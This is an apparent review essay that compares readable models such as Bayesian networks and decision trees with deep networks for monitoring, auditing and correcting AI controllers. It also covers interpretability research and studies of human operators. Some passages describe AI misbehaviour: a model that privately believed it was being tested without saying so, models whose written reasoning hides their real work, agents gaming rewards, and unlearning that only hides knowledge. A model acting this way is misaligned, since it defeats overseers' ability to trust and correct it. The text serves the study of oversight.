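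| Method | Shop | Courtyard | Drone, forwards | Drone, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situations and particle filter | 1.65 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Similar image, local training | 1.60 | 23.00 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Similar image, pre-trained | 0.73 | 1.28 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The four sides of the courtyard look alike, so the locally trained image search often chose the wrong side. The particle filter could keep several guesses until later images ruled some out. In the other places, the pre-trained search was more accurate. It also beat the particle filter in the courtyard, with an error of 0.72 metres, when Slavic and colleagues prevented it from making implausibly large jumps.

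The model worked well with relatively few situations. In the courtyard, the average error was 4.98 metres with 8 situations, 1.13 with 27, 0.98 with 45 and 1.05 with 150. A designer could therefore choose 27 situations, which a person can reasonably inspect, and lose little accuracy.

Grouping by position and image together also made the situations easier to recognise. With 45 situations, a single courtyard image was enough to identify the correct one 78% of the time, compared with 69% when the groups used position data alone. But places that look alike can fall into the same group even when the vehicle moves through them differently, which makes the velocity predictions less precise.

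Slavic and colleagues describe the model as explainable, but they judged this from statistics about the groups without asking people to use them. The model can calculate surprise separately for the video, the position and the choice of situation. They argue that this would show engineers which part to retrain. They did not evaluate these alarms, and their vehicle takes no actions of its own.

In the doctoral thesis *Imitation learning in multi-sensor self-aware autonomous systems*, from the same two universities, Alemaw (2025) extends the approach to choosing actions. This makes the model a controller as well as a monitor, so its mistakes can affect the steering directly.

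### What a person can do with an alarm

A risk monitor can show which variable triggered the alarm. If the bow-tie monitor's estimate rises because the left camera is blocked, an operator can clean the lens or take the car out of service. But the monitor does not explain why the deep network drives badly with a blocked camera, or provide a way to repair the network. Correcting a wrong probability in the monitor changes when the system stops, but not how the car drives until then.

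The threshold and tables determine when the system will stop, so the operator can predict that part of its behaviour. They do not help to predict how the network will steer while the risk stays below the threshold.

A low risk means only that the listed dangers are unlikely. Asaadi and colleagues deliberately left obstacles out of the taxiing monitor, so it could give a high probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the centre line even if the aircraft were heading straight for a truck parked on that line. The bow-tie diagram for the car includes pedestrians and other vehicles in the car's path, but it has no branch for skidding off an icy road.

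Detectors of unfamiliar images partly fill this gap. The truck might trigger the taxiing monitor's flag, which would make the aircraft's position less certain. The aircraft might then stop, but the reason displayed would be wrong. Ice that looks like an ordinary wet road would probably not trigger such a detector. A fault in a shared sensor can also escape detection. The taxiing monitor uses the same camera as the deep network, so if the camera were knocked slightly to one side, both could misjudge the position in the same way.

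Surprise monitors work without a list of dangers, but they cannot distinguish danger from novelty. The Genoa vehicle might react the same way to a truck on its route and a new flower bed. A designer can add the surprise signal to a risk monitor as a variable, much as the taxiing and bow-tie monitors use their detectors of unfamiliar images, but this requires an estimate of how often unfamiliar scenes are dangerous.

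The Genoa design can store abnormal data and train a new model on them, so that similar events no longer count as abnormal. This is risky because, after enough emergency stops, the new model would classify a pedestrian stepping in front of the vehicle as normal and raise no alarm. A person therefore has to decide which abnormal events the model may learn.

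## The arguments for and against inspectable structure

A monitor can limit a deep controller's actions without explaining its decisions. Advocates of inspectable structure also want people to be able to read the reasons for a decision. Some of their best-known arguments concern banks and courts, where the person affected may demand the reasons.

### Auditing a loan decision

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning program to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The program is not given the applicants' race, but its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When the bank submits ten applications that human judges consider equally good, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. It may be nearly impossible to find out why if the program is a complicated neural network, but if it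 is a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in very poor areas.

One argument for inspectable structure is that people can correct an unfair decision only if they can find out which facts led to it. A Bayesian network stores those facts as named variables joined by visible arrows, while a neural network spreads them over unlabelled weights. On this argument, anyone who must audit a system should prefer the Bayesian network, at least if the two perform equally well.

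The ten test applications expose the bias without anyone looking inside the program. Reading the program also shows the cause, which the bank needs to know before it can fix the fault. But removing the address may not be enough. If the network also contains the applicant's first name or school, these can carry some of the same information, so the auditor has to follow every path from them to the decision.

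Bostrom and Yudkowsky also describe a limit on what inspection can achieve. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its individual moves. If they had chosen its move for every position themselves, it would have played no better than they did. They could only be confident that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Similarly, inspecting a very capable general system might confirm that it is looking for acceptable solutions without revealing which one it will find. Unreadable weights do not explain why Deep Blue's moves were hard to predict, since it did not use a neural network.

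### Labels and size

Luke Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) quotes the loan argument but adds that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no easier to understand than a large neural network. Muehlhauser also asks how transparency changes with scale. A system of 200 logical rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but it is not obvious how 100,000 rules would compare with 100,000 nodes.

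Suppose every variable in a Bayesian network has two values and three parents, so that each variable's probability table has eight rows. A person who spent half a minute on each row could read the 1,600 rows of a 200-node network in about 13 hours, but would need more than three working years to read the 800,000 rows of a 100,000-node network.

A person would not have to read a whole Bayesian network to inspect it. MIRI points out that a person can query the network about a particular subject, which may not be possible with a set of logical rules. Query languages such as BayesL already allow this. But a query has to refer to a variable in the network, so an engineer can ask for the probability of an obstacle only if a node represents obstacles. MIRI also asks how much of a system's transparency comes from the software used to inspect it. Good inspection software could show the few variables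 that mattered most to a decision, but it could not add a concept that the network lacks.

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that a Bayesian network is readable mostly because of its labels. In its example, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The same mathematics could describe how someone's sleep depends on exercise and room temperature. If random strings replaced the names, the network would make the same predictions, but a reader would have to work out what each node represented, as with a neural network. Labels can also do harm, because people who see a node called "tree" may not check whether it responds to trees.

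Leakage in concept layers supports this argument, since a value labelled "tops" can also contain hidden information about the type of garment. The argument is weaker for nodes that engineers connect to something measurable. In the fog example, engineers know the Alarm node stands for the alarm because they connected it to the detector, and they can check its table against recorded alarms.

A reply published with the essay accepts its main point but objects to the title. A probabilistic model often needs fewer parameters than a deep network for the same problem. A model with 5 parameters is easier to interpret than one with 5,000, even if neither has labels, but nobody can interpret a model with a trillion parameters or one with a quadrillion. The advantage of a Bayesian network therefore depends on keeping it small, which is easier for a decision about braking than for the full range of topics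 a language model covers.

### Two networks with different concepts

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a problem that would remain even if people and machines stored their knowledge in the same format. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look normal, although the AI's model of the vault might contain the information that the diamond was gone.

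"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes, for simplicity, that an AI's knowledge and a human's are both Bayesian networks. The human's network has a node for whether a diamond is in a vault. The AI's network may describe the same vault in terms of atoms, or in quantities for which people have no words. A person could then read every probability in the AI's network without learning whether the diamond was there.

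One possible solution is to train a "reporter", a second program that takes information from the AI's network and answers questions in human terms. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand themselves. In those situations, a reporter that translates what the AI's network represents would score as well as one that works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two give different answers when someone has tampered with the camera, which is when people most need accurate answers.

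Designers can avoid the mismatch by choosing the variables themselves, as in the fog example, so the vault example is a stronger objection to networks that learn their own variables than to networks that people build by hand. However, a system with hand-chosen variables cannot use any concept that the designers left out, which can make it less accurate. In the clothing test described earlier, a classifier limited to the true concepts was far less accurate than a model that could pass hidden information through them.

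### High-stakes decisions and accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a widely cited case for readable models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues against keeping an unreadable model and adding a separate explanation of its output. Such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it always matched the original model, it could replace that model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a defendant or patient cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

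Rudin adds the factual claim that for many serious decisions, a readable model can be about as accurate as an unreadable one. The paper's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and can use more than 100 facts about a person. On data from Florida, three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant's lawyer can check the facts these rules use in a few minutes but may never notice a typing error in a long questionnaire.

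If both premises are true, courts that use an unreadable model lose the ability to check it and gain nothing in return. Most critics question the premise about accuracy. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Nusser wrote in 2009 that neural networks are hard to interpret but usually predict better than rules, decision trees and linear models, which are easy to interpret. Nusser still wanted readable models in safety-related systems, because nobody can prove that a neural network will perform well on every input, and a wrong decision may be impossible to reverse.

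Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. When the data are a table with meaningful columns, many different models often have almost the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. But as Lipton pointed out, a linear model with many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so a simple kind of model may stop being readable once it is made as accurate as a deep network.

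The evidence from the systems described earlier is mixed. Replacing a deep policy with linear rules reduced the average return on SimpleGoal but not on MountainCar. The result seems to depend on whether the readable part contains the information needed for the decision. Age and criminal record may be enough for a rough forecast of rearrest, but no short list of variables contains everything in a camera image. This is one reason many hybrids leave perception to a deep network.

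A less accurate model can still be the safer choice if people catch more of its mistakes. Suppose a deep controller makes 10 errors in 1,000 emergencies and a readable controller makes 12. If supervisors catch 2 of the deep controller's errors and 6 of the readable controller's, 8 errors remain with the deep controller and 6 with the readable one. If they catch only 2 from each, the readable controller is worse. Only experiments with people can show how many errors supervisors actually catch.

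### Proof and a trusted model of the world

An auditor can check only some of a system's decisions. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that aims for mathematical guarantees instead. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) summarises its three parts. A *world model* predicts the effects of actions, a *safety specification* defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a *verifier* checks whether an action or policy would violate the specification.

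The case for this programme starts from the fact that no one can test a powerful system on every input. A proof can cover untested inputs, but a proof about the effects of an action relies on a model of the world and can be wrong if that model is wrong. The programme therefore needs a world model that people have good reason to trust, which a deep network's weights do not provide.

Engineers already use formal proofs for flight control software, pacemakers and parts of operating systems. MIRI quotes two reasons to expect less from them elsewhere. Fox argued in 1993 that a proof is only as good as the designers' ability to anticipate the conditions of use, and that most real environments contain events nobody can list beforehand. Bowen and Hinchey reported in 1995 that one project, often cited as a major success for formal methods, had applied them to only about a tenth of its system. The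 formal checks on Bayesian networks described earlier have the same limitation.

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid relying on a single model. Their system holds many theories of the world and uses Bayes' rule to give each one a probability based on the data. They compare the theories to a committee in which one member is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can fail if that member is in the minority, but the highest risk that any member predicts is never lower than the true risk. Always following the most pessimistic member would forbid almost everything, so the system ignores theories that are very implausible given the data.

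Suppose a car approaches a crossing, and its designers will accept a collision risk of at most 1%. It has three theories about the pedestrians there:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Collision risk if the car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| They always wait | 90% | 0.1% |
| They usually wait | 8% | 0.8% |
| They often step out | 2% | 20% |

The average risk, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.55%, so a car that used the average would drive on. The cautious method works as follows:

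1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable.
2. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It uses the highest risk among the theories it has kept.

With α at 5%, the method drops the last theory because its probability is only 2%, below the required 5%. The highest risk among the remaining theories is 0.8%, so the car drives on. With α at 1%, the method keeps that theory, the highest risk is 20%, and the car brakes.

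The guarantee holds because the observations come from the true theory, so Bayesian updating is unlikely to lower that theory's probability very far. For any δ between 0 and 1, the chance that it ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability, the method keeps the true theory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the highest risk among the kept theories is at least as high as the risk under the true theory.

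Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from one fixed distribution. Once the system has enough data, it can pick the theory with the highest product of probability and risk, and that theory's risk will be at least the true risk. In the example, this is the theory that pedestrians often step out. The result does not give the amount of data needed. It also does not apply to most controllers, because their actions affect what they observe next.

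### What the bounds assume

Both results require the true theory to be on the list with a starting probability above zero, and the list must be countable, so that its theories could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A hand-built Bayesian network can easily exclude the true theory. If detector errors repeat from one moment to the next but the network has no arrow between successive readings, it gives the true pattern zero probability. With independent data, the belief would settle on the theories closest to the truth, but their estimates of the risk could still be too low.

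Someone also has to define harm and ensure that the data contain information about it, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They discuss a danger similar to the vault with the tampered camera, in which one theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the system records harm. While the recording works, no observation can distinguish the theories. If it fails, the wrong theory fits the observations better. A small enough α keeps both theories on the list, so the system can try to avoid the first act of tampering, as long as tampering is harm under the true theory.

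The assumptions about probability make the method very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The payouts depend on one of 1,024 hidden patterns, all equally likely at the start, and the machine explodes if a payout is too high. For the guarantee to hold with a probability of 95%, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. A theory with about that share of the total probability can then be enough to forbid an action.

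In 10,000 simulated games for each setting, a low α led to few explosions, but the method rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the method rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as taking the average risk over all the theories. The limit on each action's risk also matters because risk accumulates over a game. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in a game of 25 actions would be 93%.

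Finally, the system must be able to calculate the probabilities and find the most cautious plausible theory while it runs. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the probabilities quickly, and they ask how to prevent an agent from finding loopholes in the estimates. Their proofs do not require anyone to understand the theories, so a system could store an explicit belief, calculate a valid bound and still be as hard to read as the braking network. The bounds would help people limit what a system does, but they do not show that people could foresee or correct its behaviour.

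### Whether the difficulty comes from the domain

Some defenders of deep learning consider the search for readable alternatives a distraction. They point out that the brains of intelligent animals and the most general AI systems both consist of huge numbers of simple connected units. Neural networks also overtook the specialised systems that programmers had spent many years building for translation, speech and vision. Today's networks are relatively easy to study compared with other systems of connected units, because their matrix calculations happen in a fixed order and anyone with the model file can read the numbers. Artificial neurons that fired at irregular times, as those in the brain do, would be much harder to follow.

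Their central premise is that a model is hard to read because of its domain, the subject it has to learn, rather than because of its matrices. People can write about anything that exists or could exist, so a model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, has to represent a vast amount about the world. Such a model would be hard to read in any format, including as a Bayesian network, which would also be vast.

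Critics reply that if researchers can ever explain a deep network, a readable version of it must exist, so people might have been able to build that version directly. Defenders answer that a readable version can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, one common type of neural network can be converted exactly into a decision tree, but the tree may be enormous, and a program that learned only trees might never have found it. Chess partly supports the critics, because the formulas that programmers wrote by hand to judge positions worked reasonably well before neural networks replaced them.

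The critics also argue that the format affects how easily people can correct a system, even in a complicated domain. A conventional program could store in one place the fact that penguins live in Antarctica. Changing that entry to Canada would change both the program's poems and its answers about Canadian wildlife. A designer could also separate a system's knowledge of the world from its rule for choosing actions, so that the rule is easy to read even though the knowledge is not. Some defenders of deep learning welcome this kind of separation but expect it to be possible only to a limited extent.

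For controllers, the domain explains less of the difficulty of inspection. The braking network and the MountainCar policy both have fairly simple tasks, but they are hard to inspect because their format is a set of weights that nobody can read.

Research on image recognition also suggests that the format matters. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines InceptionV1, a network that researchers have often used to study how deep networks work. Almost none of the neurons (individual units) in its last layer had an obvious meaning. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a version with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The network's size and training data stayed the same, so the domain could not have caused the difference.

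This does not refute the domain argument for language models, which cover a much larger subject. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) responds to Goodfire's results by returning to the original purpose of such research. Researchers wanted to explain and anticipate the new and sometimes harmful ways language models can behave in situations outside their training data. Knowing what a neuron usually responds to is only part of that task.

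### Reading the deep network directly

If people could read deep networks directly, they would have less need for an added map or Bayesian network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have spent years trying to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that they first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts and concluded that there were none. In 2023, they had some success with *features*, combinations of neurons that seemed to represent one concept.

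By 2025, this approach had also disappointed them. Different teams found different features in the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text or even unrelated text. An engineer who trusted a feature's label could be misled, as could one who trusted the name of a node in a learned Bayesian network. In practical tasks such as detecting lies, features generally did no better than simpler methods.

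Cammarata now argues that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of the neurons studied have one main job when a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reactions, calls the work important but warns that the 90% and 1.7% figures do not measure the same thing. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job.

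If 2% to 4% of neurons remained unexplained, a model with a million neurons would have 20,000 to 40,000 unexplained ones. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not show how they act together.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons in open language models and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. Adjusting a model's neurons changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did, so reading neurons directly offers some means of correcting a model as well as detecting problems.

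In the same study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who checked only the models' answers would have thought the correction had worked.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to translate its internal values into sentences. One describes a list of internal values in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

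Because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward a true description, the description could be plausible but wrong, a danger Lipton also saw in other explanations of trained models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods for this reason, and an operator acting on a single description would need a similar check.

The two best-known industrial teams in this field have also lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had aimed to explain a network's mechanisms completely but found this difficult. It now concentrates on work that should improve safety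 within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that use a model's internal values.

One reason for the change is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what matters. Translating internal values into text has proved more practical than a complete explanation. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

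This change strengthens the case for inspectable structure in proof and correction. A complete account of a network's mechanisms could have supplied the trusted model that a proof needs and shown engineers which part to change, but nobody can now count on having one soon. The change also strengthens the case for direct reading as a way to notice faults, because its tools already find problems in models far larger than any Bayesian network that people can read. Designers of hybrids have a new reason for caution, because a model's written reasoning is also a readable component, and it becomes less informative as the model learns to do more of the work outside it.

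## Whether people control inspectable systems better

A readable component helps only if someone reads it correctly and acts on it. Most of the experiments described so far did not test whether people could do this. A program supplied the corrections in the concept-layer tests, and nobody asked an operator to predict an agent's behaviour from its stubbornness setting. Fewer studies have tested people, and most of those used models far simpler than a deep controller.

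### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. The model used either two facts about each flat (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the ordinary flats, but only some saw the model's formula.

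The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 flats, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two flats, chosen to make the model err, had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both flats far too high.

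People who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's output much better than the other groups did, by about 0.9 standard deviations. (This figure and the next two are calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes.) But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model's estimates were better than theirs.

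People who could see a formula corrected the model's mistake on the three-bathroom flat less than people who could not. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a repeat with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average. People who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst at predicting the model's output, and their own price estimates were less accurate than those of the other groups with a model. Most Bayesian networks have far more than eight numbers in their tables.

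Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the flat. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note saying that a flat was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. A car's display might therefore work better if it warned that a situation was unfamiliar before showing the probabilities behind a decision.

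The participants were members of the public who could not change the model. An engineer who saw its weight of $350,000 per bathroom could have added a rule about bedrooms. The experiments therefore tested whether people could predict the model's output and notice its mistakes, but not whether they could correct or stop it.

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) reports more encouraging results from a task that participants completed using explanations of a model's output. They needed 8.00 steps on average with a model trained to be easier to explain, and 11.45 with a normally trained one. They also found the first model's explanations more useful. But a simple program given the same task also did better with the first model, so the model being easier to work with may have helped people as much as understanding it did.

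### People using Bayesian networks and maps

*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020) provides the clearest evidence that Bayesian networks help people. In its experiment, 59 members of the public worked on three difficult problems about uncertain evidence, with two and a half hours for each. In some of the problems, as in the fog example, evidence for one cause made another less likely. Of the participants, 29 built Bayesian networks with a software tool that guided them through choosing variables, drawing arrows and filling in tables. The other 30 had general advice on probability and a blank document.

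On the questions the problems explicitly asked, the group with the tool earned 48% of the marks and the group without it earned 20%. The difference was 1.62 times the standard deviation of the group without the tool. On the full marking scheme, which also included marks for explanations, the scores were 48% and 32%, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations.

These effects are large, but part of the gain may come from extra practice, because the group with the tool had up to three and a half hours of training and the other group had one and a half. People who build a network also know what each node stands for and why each arrow is there, whereas a supervisor usually has to read someone else's network in seconds rather than hours.

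There is less evidence on how well people read self-organising maps. In one experiment, 20 people explored the same geographical data in six kinds of display. An ordinary map worked better for finding and ranking places, while pictures of a self-organising map, coloured by one variable at a time, worked better for seeing how variables were related. This supports using self-organising maps to study a controller's data, but the participants were not supervising a machine.

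### Operators in a simulated control room

The experiment closest to a person supervising a hybrid system took place in a simulated chemical plant. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, gave 25 people a support system that combined an influence diagram with deep reinforcement learning. Another 23 had only on-screen procedures. Most of the 48 were students, many taking a master's degree in chemical engineering.

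The support system works in four steps:

1. The diagram checks whether the latest readings fit together. If automatic control is on but the nitrogen flow is low, the two readings are less likely together than their separate probabilities would suggest, so the program reports a conflict.
2. It looks for a fault that would explain the readings. If "control valve failure" removes the conflict, it reports that fault.
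3. It predicts the plant's state for the next ten minutes and finds the action with the lowest expected cost. In one case, it recommends setting the nitrogen flow by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.
4. A deep network trained for this fault suggests an exact value, such as 5.6. If the value falls outside the diagram's range, the operator sees only the range.

The readable part therefore limits the deep part, like the braking monitor described at the start. Each participant dealt with three faults. The table gives average times in seconds for each group of 21 people.

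| Fault | Switch to manual control, no support | Switch to manual control, support | Corrective action, no support | Corrective action, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature controller | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

People with support switched to manual control sooner in the first two faults, by about 1.7 and 2.5 standard deviations. They took the corrective action significantly sooner only when the nitrogen supply failed, by about 1.5 standard deviations. In the temperature controller fault, the hardest of the three, neither difference was statistically significant.

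The participants with support were faster but seemed to understand less of what was happening. They scored lower when Mietkiewicz and colleagues interrupted them with questions about the plant's current and future state, although the groups did not differ when they rated their own awareness afterwards. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people with support relied too heavily on the recommendations, whereas following the ordinary procedures took longer but taught people more about the fault. However, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a companion analysis of 47 participants, reports that the support increased awareness, so the effect on awareness is uncertain.

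Mietkiewicz and colleagues also conclude that the support reduced workload. Participants with support reported less frustration, but overall workload scores did not differ significantly.

The experiment cannot show whether an inspectable component caused the faster reactions. Participants saw recommendations and the likely fault, but they did not work with the diagram's tables or arrows. The comparison also added the diagram and the deep networks together, so it cannot separate their effects. Good advice alone may be enough to speed up reactions. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system for a nuclear plant, making 25% fewer errors and deciding 25% faster. Mietkiewicz and colleagues classify that system as rule-based, with no Bayesian network.

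### What operators did with the advice

The control-room project had 92 participants in four groups with different alarms and procedures. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of those with the support system preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures. Several did not immediately notice the system's suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps. Others tried to follow the suggestions and the procedures together, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the suggestions.

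In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the group with paper procedures and colour-coded alarms rated its procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups rated theirs. Ratings measure what people liked, which can differ from what helped them.

The design of the display can cause mistakes that improving the diagram's probabilities would not prevent. One participant accidentally shut down the simulated plant while trying to close a window, because the "close" and "emergency shutdown" buttons were both blue.

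### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

These experiments gave mixed results, but inspection has exposed serious faults in particular models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, the area under the curve (the measure used earlier for the vehicle alarms) was 86% for a neural network and 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact one weight.

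A separate system that learned readable rules had a rule that asthma lowered pneumonia patients' risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix this, such as removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have appeared to be at low risk because they received extra care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but an engineer could correct this by changing one weight.

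Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients. It adds up scores read from one curve for each of 46 facts about a patient and one coloured grid for each of ten pairs of facts. On 4,352 other patients, its area under the ROC curve was 85.7%, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression. The new model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. A doctor could delete the asthma term or redraw it to show a higher risk, without retraining the rest. But the data include too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to estimate how much higher the risk should be.

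The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same explanation, but would investigate before changing those terms. People can find strange patterns by reading the model, but they need medical knowledge to decide whether a pattern is a fault.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that the neural network was accurate on test data. An ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed the asthma problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same special care. Correcting the asthma term would probably make a model look slightly less accurate on those data.

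A different black-box test could have found the asthma problem. Testers could have changed asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They could have done the same for each of the 46 facts. But a neural network can treat the same fact differently in different patients, so they would have had to repeat the test on many records. In the readable model, the asthma term is the same for everyone, and a doctor can see it at a glance.

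### The Pong player that ignored the ball

The second case involves a controller for Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent that chooses its moves from named quantities. One program lists the objects on the screen, and another calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and a third program converts the network into a decision tree. In their tests on nine Atari games, such agents performed about as well as ordinary deep agents or better, although some had extra guidance from the researchers.

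The decision tree for Pong compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of its opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the opponent's paddle height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's height. The ball also flickers, which makes the paddle easier to track than the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues tested this by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep agents. Pictures of which parts of the screen had influenced the deep agents had not revealed this weakness. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a person looking at them would have thought the agents were watching the ball.

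The fix was to remove the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use. An agent restricted this way played well whether or not the opponent was visible. With an ordinary deep agent, an engineer would have to remove the opponent some other way, such as by erasing it from every image before training.

Hiding the opponent is a black-box test, and it exposed the fault in agents whose workings nobody could inspect. The decision tree helped by showing which test to run. Without the tree, a tester could still have hidden each of Pong's few objects in turn. But a street scene has far more objects, and hiding one may create an image that the controller would never encounter on the road.

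Some faults are visible from an agent's behaviour alone. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys because this earned more points. Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the agent then completed the level.

The Pong agent received nearly perfect information about objects from the game's memory, which is an unusual advantage. Delfosse and colleagues also tested neural versions of their agents with 5% of objects missing and small errors in position, and only the results on Kangaroo clearly suffered. A car's camera can make larger and more persistent errors. In both the pneumonia and Pong cases, expert researchers with time to look found the faults. Neither case shows how often an ordinary operator would find such a fault, or how many other faults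 the experts missed.

### Use in safety-critical work

Researchers often study Bayesian networks and deep networks for safety-critical systems, but mostly separately. Wang and Chung (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems*, chose 92 papers from 3,087 search results and found that these were the two most widely used techniques. The work on Bayesian networks mainly analysed system reliability, while the work on deep networks mostly concerned image classification, including how to test and verify it. The review counts papers, so it does not show how many plants or vehicles use either technique.

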